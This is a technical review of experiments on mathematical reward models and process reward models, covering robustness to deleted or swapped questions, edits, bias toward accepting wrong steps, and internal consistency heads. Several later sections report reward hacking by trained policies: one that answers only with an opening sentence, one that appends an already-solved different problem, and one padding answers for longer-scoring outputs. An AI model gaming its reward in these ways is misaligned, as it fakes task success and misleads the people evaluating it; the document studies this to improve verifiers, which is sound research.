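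By the same reasoning, changed numbers should matter most on the benchmarks the policy solves most often. If the new numbers make every solution wrong, the ideal verifier's average score falls by the policy's accuracy. The larger Qwen policy solves 95.7 percent of GSM8K and 41.2 percent of OlympiadBench, so the average score would fall by about 0.96 and 0.41. Xu and colleagues made their plots with the smaller policy, but GSM8K is also the easiest of their benchmarks for that policy, and they saw the largest effect there. They took the effect as a sign that the reward model depends on numerical consistency, but a verifier that checked solutions correctly would produce it too.

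Swapping the question moved the scores less than changing numbers did, which fits neither explanation well. An ideal verifier should respond equally strongly to both, since both make the solution wrong, and a scorer that detects mismatches should find even more of them when the question is swapped. The training data may explain the difference. Policies do miscopy numbers, so the data will include wrong solutions whose numbers disagree with the question. It will hardly ever include a solution to a different problem, so the reward model's score for one is hard to predict.

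These results are harder to interpret because the measure, $|r - r'|$, ignores the direction of the change. It gives 0.7 both when a correct solution falls from 0.9 to 0.2 after its question changes, which is the proper reaction, and when a wrong solution rises from 0.2 to 0.9, which is a serious failure. The plots also pool correct and incorrect solutions. In the example above, deleting the question lowers each correct solution's score by 0.043 and raises each misreading's score by 0.957. A large rise confined to the misreadings would be good evidence that the model had been using the question to catch them, but those 4 solutions would be easy to miss in a plot of all 100.

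### Why a wrong question does more damage than none

A reward model that isn't shown the question can still prefer candidate solutions with no visible faults. This is useful because many wrong solutions have such faults, especially those written by a weak policy.

Spotting such faults stops helping when the answers are paired with the wrong question. Suppose two answers to a problem about buying pens, one right and one with an arithmetic error, are both paired with a question about the speed of a train. Neither answers the question, so an ideal verifier scores both at 0 and has to choose at random. Random choice gives the policy's average accuracy and therefore no gain, which is close to what the larger Skywork model and the Llama ORM achieved. A scorer that compares the subject and numbers of the question and answer would also do no better than chance, since every candidate fails the comparison.

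These models do not score form alone, since a model that did would have kept all of its gain when the questions were swapped. The larger Skywork model lost 2.3 to 2.9 points, depending on N, while the smaller one lost 1.0 to 1.2. The larger model therefore seems to use the question more, though two models are weak evidence for a trend.

Both Llama models fell below the policy's own accuracy, which random choice alone can't explain. Perhaps a wrong question sometimes leads the reward model to prefer a worse candidate, such as a vague one that contradicts nothing. Or the comparison may be slightly unfair, because the candidates were sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which makes word choice more random, and a small model often does worse that way than when it always picks the likeliest word. If the policy's own accuracy was measured by always picking the likeliest word, the true result of choosing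 candidates at random is below 24.8.

Xu and colleagues describe the swap as shuffling questions and solutions, but don't specify whether all the candidate solutions to a problem were paired with the same wrong question. If each was paired with a different one, some of the drop in performance would come from comparing scores across unrelated questions, since some wrong questions will lower a score more than others.

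### What ranking hides

All the candidates in best-of-N answer the same question, which limits what the test can reveal about the question's role. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, spell out why. Let $c(x)$ be any quantity that depends only on the question, and define a second reward model by

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x).$$

The difference in score between any two candidates is the same under both models, so they always make the same best-of-N choice. Suppose three solutions score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 with the question, and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.0 without it. Deleting the question lowers every score by 0.3, but the rank correlation is still 1.

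The question can change which candidate a verifier chooses only if it affects the candidates' scores differently. In mathematics, this happens mostly when some candidates misread the question and others don't. If the policy rarely produces such misreadings, the question has little effect on the ranking, even when the verifier checks solutions against it carefully.

The Llama results may differ from the Skywork ones because the Llama policy misreads more questions than the Qwen policy. The Llama policy has only 1 billion parameters and solves 54.0 percent of GSM8K, so it probably misreads questions fairly often. Deleting the question lowered the Llama ORM's best-of-8 accuracy on GSM8K from 74.7 to 68.6 percent, a loss of about 80 problems out of 1,319. The Qwen policy solves 95.7 percent of the same problems, so a reward model has almost no misreadings to catch.

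The Llama results also weaken the comparison between the question and the steps. With the ORM at N = 8, average accuracy was 32.2 without the question, 32.2 without the first half of the solution and 32.6 without the second half. For that model, removing the question had about the same effect as removing either half of the solution.

Even where deleting steps did more harm, the comparison is uneven, because the steps are what the reward model is supposed to judge. If a solution starts at "50 − 28 = 22" and no earlier line explains the 28, a careful checker should become less confident. Deleting the second half of a solution also removes its answer. And because Xu and colleagues use a PRM's score for the last remaining step, that test compares a prediction made halfway through a solution with a judgment of the finished one.

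### How much of this is noise

Some of the differences are too small to interpret. At an accuracy of 85 percent on 500 problems, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15 / 500} \approx 0.016,$$

or 1.6 percentage points. For the average over all four benchmarks in the Skywork results, the standard error is about 1 point, because Minerva Math has only 272 problems and adds a good deal of noise. Comparisons on the same problems are more precise than this, since many answers don't change, but Xu and colleagues report no error bars and no count of how many answers changed.

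Accuracy can vary erratically, as the small Skywork model's results on MATH500 show. Its best result, 87.0 percent, came from choosing among 8 solutions with the second half of each removed. With 16 candidates and the same deletion, its accuracy was 83.6 percent. The model also did better without the question than with it at every number of candidates tested. This doesn't justify concluding that reading the question makes a reward model worse, and differences in the other direction call for similar caution.

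Without the question, the larger Skywork model kept 94 percent of its gain at N = 16, 60 percent at N = 8 and 80 percent at N = 4. The smaller one kept 83, 89 and 49 percent at the same values of N. The gains are only 1.4 to 3.0 points, so a half-point shift in one average can change these percentages substantially. For the 7B model at N = 16, removing the question led to 10 fewer correct answers on MATH500 and 7 more on Minerva Math. The 0.2-point difference in the overall average is therefore compatible with no loss or with the loss of a large part of the gain.

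The results for the Llama policy are easier to trust because the gains are much larger. Removing the question lowered GSM8K accuracy with the ORM by 6.1 points, which is about three and a half standard errors even if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples. Swapping the question lowered GSM8K accuracy by 20.9 points.

These reward models keep much of their ability to rank solutions when the question is removed. A good best-of-N result is therefore weak evidence that a reward model checks solutions against the question. But the experiments don't show that the models ignore the question when they have it, and the results with swapped questions suggest that they use it. Srikanth and Rudinger found the same pattern in natural language inference, where models that could manage without the context still used it when they had it.

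### Larger and newer reward models

The closest later test covers a wider range of models, but in a different field. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski study reward models that score how helpful a chatbot's responses are. In one diagnostic, they scored each response under its own prompt and under four prompts drawn at random from other conversations. They tested 13 scorers with 0.6 billion to 72 billion parameters. Three of the scorers were general language models asked to give a rating.

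Reward models scored a response higher with its own prompt than with any of four others in 86 to 99 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. A wrong prompt lowered the score by 1.2 to 4.0 standard deviations on average. Larger models did not always do better. A reward model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the right prompt the highest score 99 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for one with 8 billion.

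The effect comes from the match between prompt and response, not from some prompts getting higher scores whatever the response. When the researchers replaced every response with the same polite sentence, which thanked the user and promised to help, the original prompt won no more often than chance.

That match can still be shallow. A random prompt usually concerns another subject, so a model could reject it by comparing topics alone. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested prompts that were harder to reject, which came from a related task but asked for something else. Most models lowered their scores less for these than for random prompts. ArmoRM, for example, lowered its scores by 3.65 standard deviations for random prompts and by 1.90 for related ones. A comparison of broad topics would not easily explain the clear drop that remained, but a related prompt may also share fewer words with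 the response than the original does.

They also ran a test close to the deletion test, replacing every prompt with one fixed instruction such as "Please respond." This time they compared scores across prompts, which reveals shifts shared by all responses to one prompt. With the real prompts, a model's average score for the responses to each prompt had a correlation of 0.40 to 0.58 with the average human rating. With the fixed instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15, so the scores had lost almost all information about which prompts had received good responses. Best-of-N would not have detected that loss, because it only compares responses to the same prompt.

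Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They used an 8-billion-parameter reward model to score pairs of responses, one that people had preferred and one they had rejected, and measured the gap between the two scores. When they replaced the prompt with random others, the gaps stayed centred on their original values. They concluded that the gap depends mainly on the responses and that such a model may score the wrong response higher for a new prompt.

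The two results are compatible. Suppose the preferred response scores 5 and the rejected one 3 under the right prompt, and they score 1 and −1 under a wrong prompt. Both scores have dropped by 4, so the model clearly responds to the prompt, and yet the gap is 2 both times. Mao and colleagues describe this by splitting the score into two parts,

$$r(x, y) = r_1(x, y) + r_2(y),$$

where $r_2$ depends only on the response and $r_1$ also needs the prompt. Their measurement shows that $r_2$ accounts for much of the gap in that model's training data. This isn't necessarily a fault. A garbled response is worse than a clear one under almost any prompt, and when neither response is relevant, there may be no right preference for the model to get wrong. The decisive cases are prompts that ought to reverse the preference, and random replacement will rarely produce one.

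In Xu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, using the wrong question removed nearly all of the selection gain for three of the four models. Correct and incorrect solutions to a mathematics problem often look equally well written, so their scores may differ less once the question no longer fits. Scores between 0 and 1 also can't differ much when every candidate scores close to 0.

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained small reward models on 25 overlapping subsets of two human preference datasets to compare the models' accuracy on a pair of responses when it was in the training data and when it was held out. On unseen pairs, the models relied heavily on simple features such as length and compliance with the request. In one dataset, the strongest influence was which language model had written each response. A partial rerun with a larger model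 led to the same conclusions.

Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that such models can't yet judge quality when it depends on context, and they cite Xu and colleagues among the evidence that reward models respond to features that don't cause human preference. Their own experiment supports the concern that reward models rely on shortcuts, but they didn't remove or replace any prompts. Some of the features they measured, such as whether a response complies with a request, also depend on the prompt.

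None of these three studies repeats the deletion test on a larger reward model for mathematics, and there is reason to doubt that results on helpfulness carry over. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the form of the training labels affects how much a wrong prompt lowers a model's score. When they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on labels of 1 for the better response and 0 for the worse one, the penalty for a wrong prompt was 1.95 standard deviations, 0.81 less than with full ratings. A 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on 0-and-1 labels had a penalty of only 0.71. Reward models for mathematics usually train on 0-and-1 labels too, although theirs mark correctness rather than preference.

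Formatting can matter just as much. For four of the five main models that use an end-of-text marker, leaving it out reduced the wrong-prompt penalty by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations, even though the wording of the prompt and response stayed the same. A solution with its second half cut off also lacks its usual ending, so some of the effect that Xu and colleagues attribute to missing reasoning may come from the missing ending instead.

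Two reward models for the same task can also fail in different ways. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), a Qwen PRM often missed that a solution belonged to another question but caught some errors in the reasoning, while a Skywork PRM did the reverse.

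## How do reward models respond to edited solutions and to being trained against?

Besides deleting or swapping the question, experimenters can edit the solution to see whether the score depends on the reasoning or the wording. Training a policy on the scores is a harsher test because the policy shifts toward whatever text the reward model scores highest, including text no experimenter would think to write.

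Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues ran both tests on public PRMs in *Reward Under Attack* and concluded that the models detect fluency more than they verify reasoning. Their edit results don't fit that conclusion well, and their training results have other possible explanations.

### Eight kinds of edit

Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o edit questions and solutions from ProcessBench. Two 7-billion-parameter PRMs, one from Skywork and one from Qwen, scored each solution before and after the edit. The Skywork model predicts whether a solution will succeed, so the researchers used its score for the last step. The Qwen model looks for the first wrong step, so they used its lowest step score. The last two columns give the average change in score.

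| Edit | Example | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Compute the sum of the first three terms" becomes "Add the initial three numbers together" | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | The solution spells out at length why it divides both sides by 4 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | A sentence introducing a formula becomes shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | Josh's total of 4 apples comes before the reason for it | −0.03 | −0.02 |
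| Question swapped | A solution about Jeff's walk to work follows a question about ropes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | Jeff's work is now 8 miles away, but the solution still uses 3 | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Assumption invented | A solution about remainders adds that *a* and *b* are both greater than 20 | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | Only the solution is left | −0.07 | −0.20 |

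The first four edits shouldn't change a good verifier's score, and they hardly changed the measured scores. The standard deviations of the changes were also small, at 0.08 or less.

GPT-4o wrote and checked the edits. For the first four kinds, it had to confirm that the wording had changed but the mathematics and conclusion had not. For the others, it had to confirm that the intended fault was present. The researchers then inspected by hand the pairs whose scores had changed by more than 0.5. This makes the models look slightly steadier than they are, because faulty rewordings were more likely to be discarded if they had changed the score a lot. The effect is probably small, since discarding 2 percent of the pairs, with an average drop of 0.6, would shift the mean by about 0.01.

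Changing the numbers in the question lowered the Qwen model's average score by 0.85, even though the solution stayed just as fluent. That drop is hard to explain if the model only detects fluency, and the form scorer from the pen example would have given the same score before and after the edit. But the matching scorer's score would have changed too, so this edit can't show that the model follows the reasoning.

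The invented assumption is more informative. In the example, comparing numbers would not expose it, because the problem already mentions 20, and the arithmetic is correct. The Qwen model responds to the unsupported claim, but it may be reacting only to the word "assuming", since the researchers didn't test a harmless assumption that the question does state.

Skywork's much smaller drop on this edit isn't necessarily a failure. An added assumption can leave the calculations and final answer unchanged. In that case, the edit should have little effect on the score from a model that predicts whether the answer is right, but should clearly lower the score from one that looks for the first wrong step.

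### Which model reacts to a swapped question

The main text and appendix of *Reward Under Attack* give conflicting results for swapped questions. According to the main text, the Skywork model reliably penalises them, with score changes clustered around −0.8, while the Qwen model mostly keeps its high scores. In the appendix table, the Qwen model has the larger average drop, 0.32 compared with 0.20 for Skywork.

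These can't both be right. The table gives a standard deviation of 0.25 for the Skywork changes, so a change of −0.8 lies 2.4 standard deviations below the mean. For a distribution of any shape, the share of values at least $k$ standard deviations below the mean is at most

$$\frac{1}{1 + k^2} = \frac{1}{1 + 2.4^2} \approx 0.15.$$

If the table is correct, no more than 15 percent of the changes can have been −0.8 or lower, so drops of that size are far from reliable. But the mistake may be in the table, which lists the same mean and standard deviation for the Skywork model with the question swapped and with the question removed. That could be a copying error.

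The experiment therefore can't establish which of the two models is better at rejecting a solution to another problem. In both versions, at least one model still gives such a solution much of the original score, when the score should drop to nearly 0. In the table, the Qwen model's scores change least with removal and most with changed numbers, the same order that Xu and colleagues found for a small Skywork model. The results here also show the direction of the changes, and the scores mostly fell.

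### Other tests of wording and form

Other reward models are much more sensitive to wording. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models at or near the top of the public RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024. The models had between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters, and most were general-purpose models for judging chatbot responses. RewardBench pairs a better response with a worse one, and a model's accuracy is how often it prefers the better one. The researchers applied 28 kinds of change to the benchmark that should not affect which response is better.

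Paraphrasing the prompt and both responses lowered the accuracy of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter chat model from 91 to 75 percent, and that of a 70-billion-parameter judge from 92 to 82 percent. When Wu and colleagues added the comment "bad" to each line of the correct programs and "good" to each line of the wrong ones, the Skywork model's accuracy fell from 93 to 22 percent. Its accuracy stayed at 93 percent when they added "bad" to every line of both programs.

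The paraphrasing test left out mathematics and code, so the closest comparison with the PRMs is a test that changed the answer format. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the right solution always puts its answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under a heading. The format is an accidental cue to correctness, as the word "nobody" is to contradiction in natural language inference. Swapping the two formats lowered the Skywork chat model's accuracy from 95 to 73 percent. InternLM2, a 20-billion-parameter model, went from 94 to 95 percent, so not every model relied on the cue.

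Several differences could explain why the PRMs seemed so much steadier. They were built for mathematics, and rewording a mathematical solution leaves most of its equations unchanged. Tiwari and colleagues also filtered out rewordings that changed the meaning, whereas Wu and colleagues relied on small manual checks of their paraphrases.

The two studies also measured different things. A small change in scores can reverse a preference between two responses if their scores started close together. For the Skywork PRM, rewording changed scores by amounts with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the changes to two scores are independent and normally distributed, the gap between them changes with a standard deviation of about 0.07. A pair that started 0.05 apart will then swap places about 24 percent of the time, while a pair that started 0.5 apart will almost never do so. Scores can therefore change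 by close to zero on average even when choices among similar candidates are unstable.

PRM scores are also less stable when an edit changes the steps and not just the words. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested five PRMs on 4,687 solutions, roughly half of which contained a deliberate error. Their edits added redundant steps such as restatements, reordered independent steps, or added words such as "clearly". Redundant steps raised the Qwen PRM's score by more than a tenth in 47.6 percent of solutions. Reordering did the same to a Skywork PRM's score in 30.2 percent.

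The effect of redundant steps is partly arithmetic. The researchers' analysis treats a solution's score as the average of its step scores. If $k$ steps have an average score of $\bar r$, adding $m$ steps with an average score of $\bar r_{\text{new}}$ changes the total by

$$\frac{m}{k + m}\,(\bar r_{\text{new}} - \bar r).$$

If four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, their average is 0.725. Adding two harmless restatements that score 0.95 each raises the average to 0.80, an increase of just over 10%. The lowest score is still 0.2, so the overall score would not change under the rule that Tiwari and colleagues used for the Qwen model.

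Counting relative increases also exaggerates the problem, since it includes a rise from 0.02 to 0.03. But the edits did make the scores less informative about correctness. The correlation between the two fell from 0.43 to 0.35 for the Qwen model with redundant steps, and from 0.41 to 0.30 for the Skywork model with reordered ones. Some of the score changes after reordering may have been justified, because 11.3 percent of the reordered solutions in a sample that people checked were no longer valid. Shihab and colleagues removed the invalid solutions they found, but they checked only 500 edited solutions in all.

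### Wrong steps that score as right

Edit experiments compare a solution's scores before and after an edit. Researchers can also count how many wrong steps a reward model accepts. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, using PRMBench, a benchmark of solutions with faults built into particular steps. The Qwen PRM accepted 69.3 percent of the faulty steps. In the table, ThinkPRM and GenPRM are generative verifiers, and GPT-4o is a general language model acting as a judge.

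| Model | Right steps accepted (%) | Wrong steps rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen PRM, 7B | 95.4 | 30.7 |
| ReasonEval, 7B | 95.5 | 21.2 |
| ThinkPRM, 7B | 83.3 | 50.9 |
| GenPRM, 7B | 52.3 | 73.9 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 58.2 |

Agrawal and colleagues call this overcredit bias and describe it as common to existing models. But GenPRM is an exception in their table, since it rejects most wrong steps and also nearly half of the right ones.

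The figure of 69.3 percent depends on what the benchmark counts as wrong. PRMBench includes faults of simplicity, such as redundant steps, which can be perfectly true. The Qwen model's score was 52.1 for simplicity and 71.0 for soundness. It also did better on the mistakes that policies make by themselves. On ProcessBench, it located the first error in about 55 to 71 percent of flawed solutions, depending on the source of the problems. (The paper's table labels these figures as accuracy on correct solutions, but its discussion of the results makes sense only if the labels are reversed.)

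Agrawal and colleagues attribute the bias partly to unbalanced training labels. In PRM800K, 73.1 percent of the step labels are positive, although only 14.2 percent of whole solutions are correct, because a solution with one mistake usually has several good steps before it. With the standard loss, a model that finds no evidence either way does best by giving a step a score of 0.73. This is above the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the step counts as right. More generally,

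$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{evidence})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{evidence})} = \frac{0.731}{0.269} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

The first fraction on the right is about 2.7, so the evidence must be more than 2.7 times as likely for a wrong step as for a right one before the score falls below 0.5. With balanced labels, a ratio above 1 would be enough.

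This mechanism is real, but the paper's results suggest that it explains little of the bias. The researchers continued training the Qwen model with the standard loss on balanced pairs of one right and one wrong step, and the share of wrong steps it accepted fell only from 69.3 to 67.3 percent. Using a much larger set of 132,000 pairs lowered the share only to 67.0 percent. PRISM, their full method, which trains the model to rank the two steps in each pair, brought it down to 47.1 percent, but the model then rejected 12.7 percent of right steps, up from 4.3. The Qwen team also trained this PRM on its own filtered data, so the imbalance in PRM800K is not direct evidence about the labels this model learned from.

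Wrong labels from sampling are another possible cause, as *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out. Balancing the number of positive and negative labels would not correct them.

Accepting wrong solutions limits what best-of-N can achieve. Suppose a policy is right with probability $p$, and the reward model simply accepts or rejects each solution. It accepts a share $\alpha$ of wrong solutions and rejects a share $\beta$ of right ones. As N grows, the chance that best-of-N picks a right solution approaches

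$$\frac{p(1 - \beta)}{p(1 - \beta) + (1 - p)\alpha}.$$

With $p = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0$, the limit is 83 percent, however many candidates there are. If $\beta$ rises to 0.5, the limit falls to 71 percent, so a method that reduces one kind of error by increasing the other can lose some of what it gains. Agrawal and colleagues argue that rejecting right solutions is the less serious error because it only means that more samples are needed, but that assumes $\alpha$ is 0.

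### Training a policy on the scores

The formula also shows that training on a reward model is most dangerous when the policy is rarely right. If the policy is right 4 percent of the time and the reward model has $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0$, only 17 percent of the solutions the reward model accepts are correct.

Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy under roughly these conditions, using a general-purpose Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American math competition for high-school students. They used GRPO, which samples a group of solutions to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The PRM's score was the only reward.

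In one run, the reward from the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never got above 3 to 4 percent, or about one of the 30 problems. In the other run, the reward from the Qwen PRM reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to 0.

The rising scores for wrong solutions are clear cases of reward hacking, but they are weaker evidence of how the same reward models would affect a policy that can solve its problems. An exact verifier would have scored almost all of this policy's solutions 0, and GRPO learns nothing from a group of solutions with identical scores. An imperfect reward model gives different scores to different wrong solutions, and those differences made up nearly all of the training signal. Agrawal and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO, and it solved none of the AIME problems with either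 of the two PRMs they tried as the reward.

The Skywork model in this run was also smaller than the one in the edit experiments, and size may matter. An automated search for strings that raise scores worked very well against the small Skywork model but had little or no success against the two larger PRMs.

### How much of the gain was style

To find out what the policy had learned from the Skywork model, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the policy's solutions to 2025 AIME problems, which they hadn't used in training. If the higher scores came from better reasoning, rewording should make no difference.

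Before training, the policy's solutions had an average score of 0.246. After training, the average was 0.641, and rewording brought it down to 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared is

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 0.43.$$

The researchers attribute this 43 percent to style and the rest to content. Neither part of that division is secure.

The 57 percent of the gain that survived rewording can hardly come from better mathematics, because the policy solved at most about one of its training problems. Rewording changes the words within the steps but keeps the equations and probably the general layout. The policy may have learned to write solutions with more steps or more impressive equations, which would survive rewording. In that case, more than 43 percent of the gain came from the form of the solutions.

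Style's share of the gap could also be smaller, because the researchers didn't reword the solutions that the policy wrote before training as a control. We therefore don't know how much rewording alone lowers scores. Rewording lowered the trained policy's scores by 26 percent. If it had the same proportional effect on the earlier solutions, their average would drop from 0.246 to 0.181. The gap between the two sets of reworded solutions would then be 0.472 − 0.181 = 0.291, which is 74 percent of the original gap, so style would account for only 26 percent.

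In the edit experiments, rewording lowered the larger Skywork model's score by only 0.02 on average, which suggests that rewording generally has a small effect. If the drop was also 0.02 here, the style share would be 0.149/0.395, or 38 percent. But the small model may be more sensitive to rewording, and a failed attempt at an AIME problem differs a lot from a typical ProcessBench solution.

### An empty answer with a perfect score

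The policy trained on the Qwen model's scores ended up responding to every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

This sentence contains no mistake, so a model that looks for wrong steps is right to give it a high score. The trouble comes from using the lowest step score as the reward for the whole solution. For a solution with step scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$,

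$$\min(r_1, \dots, r_n) \le r_1,$$

so adding a step can never raise the reward and may lower it. A flawless step checker would have given the opening sentence a score of 1 and nearly all of this policy's full attempts a score of 0. Training on it could therefore have led to the same collapse. The run shows that the reward left out any requirement to answer the question. It doesn't show that the Qwen model prefers a certain style, and giving no reward to a solution without a final answer would rule out this particular exploit.

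*Stop Summation* (2025) had already described a related collapse, in which a policy learned to put everything into one very long step. This happened because the training algorithm compared responses in a way that penalised those with more steps. In another case, adding up the step rewards led a policy to write steps that contained deliberation about the problem but didn't solve it. What a policy learns depends on both the reward model and how the algorithm combines and compares scores.

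### Policies that can solve their problems

Training on a PRM alone can work when the problems are not too hard for the policy. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) compared three rewards for training policies on moderately hard to hard MATH problems: a check of the final answer, a PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K, and a PRM trained on the same solutions without any labels. The PRM trained without labels learned from the probabilities that a general language model gave to marking each step right or wrong.

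A 1.5-billion-parameter policy specialised in mathematics reached 70.0 percent accuracy on MATH500 when trained with answer checking. It did better when trained on a PRM's score alone, reaching 74.7 percent with the human-labelled PRM and 73.5 percent with the unlabelled one.

Runs with the human-labelled PRM, however, collapsed into reward hacking after several hundred iterations, and the 74.7 percent comes from the last checkpoint before that happened. Picking that checkpoint requires a way to detect when hacking has begun. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, training on this PRM collapsed within 50 iterations, too soon for Gadetsky and colleagues to evaluate it. Runs with the unlabelled PRM finished without visible hacking for both of these policies, but failed for a third, general-purpose policy.

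This difference did not show up in best-of-N selection. When choosing among eight solutions, the PRM with human labels averaged 60.0 percent accuracy over three benchmarks, and the one without averaged 60.1 percent. Choosing among a few ordinary solutions doesn't expose a reward model to the strange ones that a policy produces during training.

Hacking can also begin after training has improved accuracy. *PAPO* (2026) reports a run in which the only reward was a score for reasoning quality. Accuracy rose to 44.0 percent over the first 300 steps. Then accuracy stopped improving and responses became much longer, because long answers earned higher scores. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6 to 2.4 percent within 100 steps, while the reward rose to its maximum of 1.0. Inability to solve the problems can't explain this collapse, so the run is better evidence against training on reward models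 alone than the AIME runs are.

### Which errors a policy exploits

The quality of each step in a mathematical solution is hard to measure, so it can be difficult to trace a hacked reward to a particular flaw. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using a task outside mathematics with an exact answer. Small programs decided whether to allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role. A 4-billion-parameter language model had to explain each decision by citing the features that caused it. The researchers could compute the true causes, so they could measure the quality of every explanation exactly.

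They then trained the model on deliberately flawed rewards. One of them checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize citing extra features. After 150 training steps, this flawed reward was 0.940, while the true quality had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. In one late explanation, the model cited eight features when three had determined the decision. Training on the exact reward raised the true quality to 0.871 on average.

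A reward that checked only the decision failed differently. Every explanation named the right decision and got full marks, so in 137 of the 150 training steps the model had no differences in reward to learn from. True quality barely changed, ending at 0.714.

These results support the worry about accepting wrong steps, with some limits. The first flawed reward did harm in all ten of the researchers' replication runs, but the amount varied and they could not explain why. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues on GSM8K in which, by contrast, wrongly rejected answers did more harm than wrongly accepted ones. The errors in that experiment were random, so a policy couldn't learn to trigger them the way it can learn to cite more features when doing so always raises its reward.

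A policy can learn to exploit a reward model that doesn't check that a solution answers the given question. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter policy trained on the verdicts of a generative verifier. The policy learned to attempt the given problem and then append a different problem that was already solved. The verifier gave these responses the full reward of 1.0, even though the attempt at the given problem had failed. Accuracy on MATH500 and AIME fell to nearly zero. The verifier did not restrict the format of responses, and stricter rules might have blocked this trick.

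## What does a model compute internally when it checks a step?

A model that verifies a step and one that only compares numbers often give the same score, so researchers have also traced which parts of a model produce its verdict. Bertolazzi and colleagues did this for solutions that carry a wrong sum through to the answer, an error that comparing numbers can't reveal.

### Tracing a verdict to its parts

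A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At every token it keeps a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and each layer adds something to it. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. Each head assigns weights that sum to 1 to the tokens it can draw on. The rest of the layer is a small network, called an MLP, that transforms the state at each token separately. The smallest models in the study have 28 layers, numbered from 0, with 12 heads per layer.

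Activation patching tests which components affect a model's output. A researcher runs the model on a solution with an error, which the model classifies as invalid, and saves the output of one attention head. She then runs it on the corrected solution, which it classifies as valid, and repeats this second run with the saved output in place of the head's own. If the classification moves toward "invalid", that head carries information about the error.

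Testing every connection between components this way would take too long, so Bertolazzi and colleagues estimated the effects. If $z$ is the signal on a connection and $P$ measures the model's preference between the two verdicts, the estimate is

$$\text{effect} \approx (z_{\text{error}} - z_{\text{correct}}) \cdot \frac{\partial P}{\partial z},$$

which is the change in the signal multiplied by the sensitivity of the verdict to it.

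### One error or the same error twice

In a typical problem, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more. The solution adds the numbers and states how many apples she has, and the model has to complete the sentence "The above reasoning is". The researchers generated thousands of such problems from eight templates, always with two single-digit numbers that add up to a two-digit one. They then introduced errors in three ways:

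- **Wrong sum:** 5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 13 apples.
- **Wrong final answer:** 5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 16 apples.
- **Consistent error:** 5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples.

Each wrong solution is paired with a correct one, and a model gets credit for the pair only if it judges both correctly. Guessing at random would score 25 percent, and always answering "valid" would score 0.

| Model | Wrong sum | Wrong final answer | Consistent error |
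|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 60.5 | 59.0 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | 99.0 | 98.5 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 87.7 | 86.4 | 12.3 |
| Phi-3 Mini, 3.8B | 89.5 | 89.4 | 41.0 |

The general Qwen model scored below chance on consistent errors because it called most of the wrong solutions valid. The mathematics version judged 99 percent of the wrong-sum pairs correctly, so it must accept at least 99 percent of correct solutions. It therefore caught at most about 4 percent of the consistent errors.

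When the text stopped at "5 + 8 =", all four models predicted the right result every time, so an inability to add is not the explanation.

### Heads that compare digits

For the general Qwen model, 53 connections, out of about 85,000 at each token, were enough to reproduce its verdicts on wrong final answers. Reproducing its verdicts on wrong sums required 245 connections, including 49 of those 53. Those 49 alone reproduced about 79 percent of the model's preference between the two verdicts on wrong sums.

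A model can spot a wrong final answer just by comparing two numbers in the solution, but to actually check the sum, it would have to add 5 and 8. If much the same machinery handles both errors, as this overlap suggests, the model is probably comparing numbers in both cases.

The attention weights show the comparison directly. At the final answer, head 2 in layer 12 gives a high weight to the matching digit of the sum. If either the sum or the final answer is 13 and the other is 16, the weight is high for the two 1s and low for the 3 and the 6. If both are 16, the weights are high for both digits, as in a correct solution. Bertolazzi and colleagues call such heads *consistency heads* and found them in all four models. These heads perform one part of what the matching scorer does in the pen example.

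To test whether these heads control the verdict, the researchers gave the general Qwen model solutions with consistent errors. In six consistency heads, all in layers 12 and 13, they replaced the attention weights with those from a solution where only the sum was wrong. The model then rejected many solutions it had previously accepted, and the other three models responded similarly.

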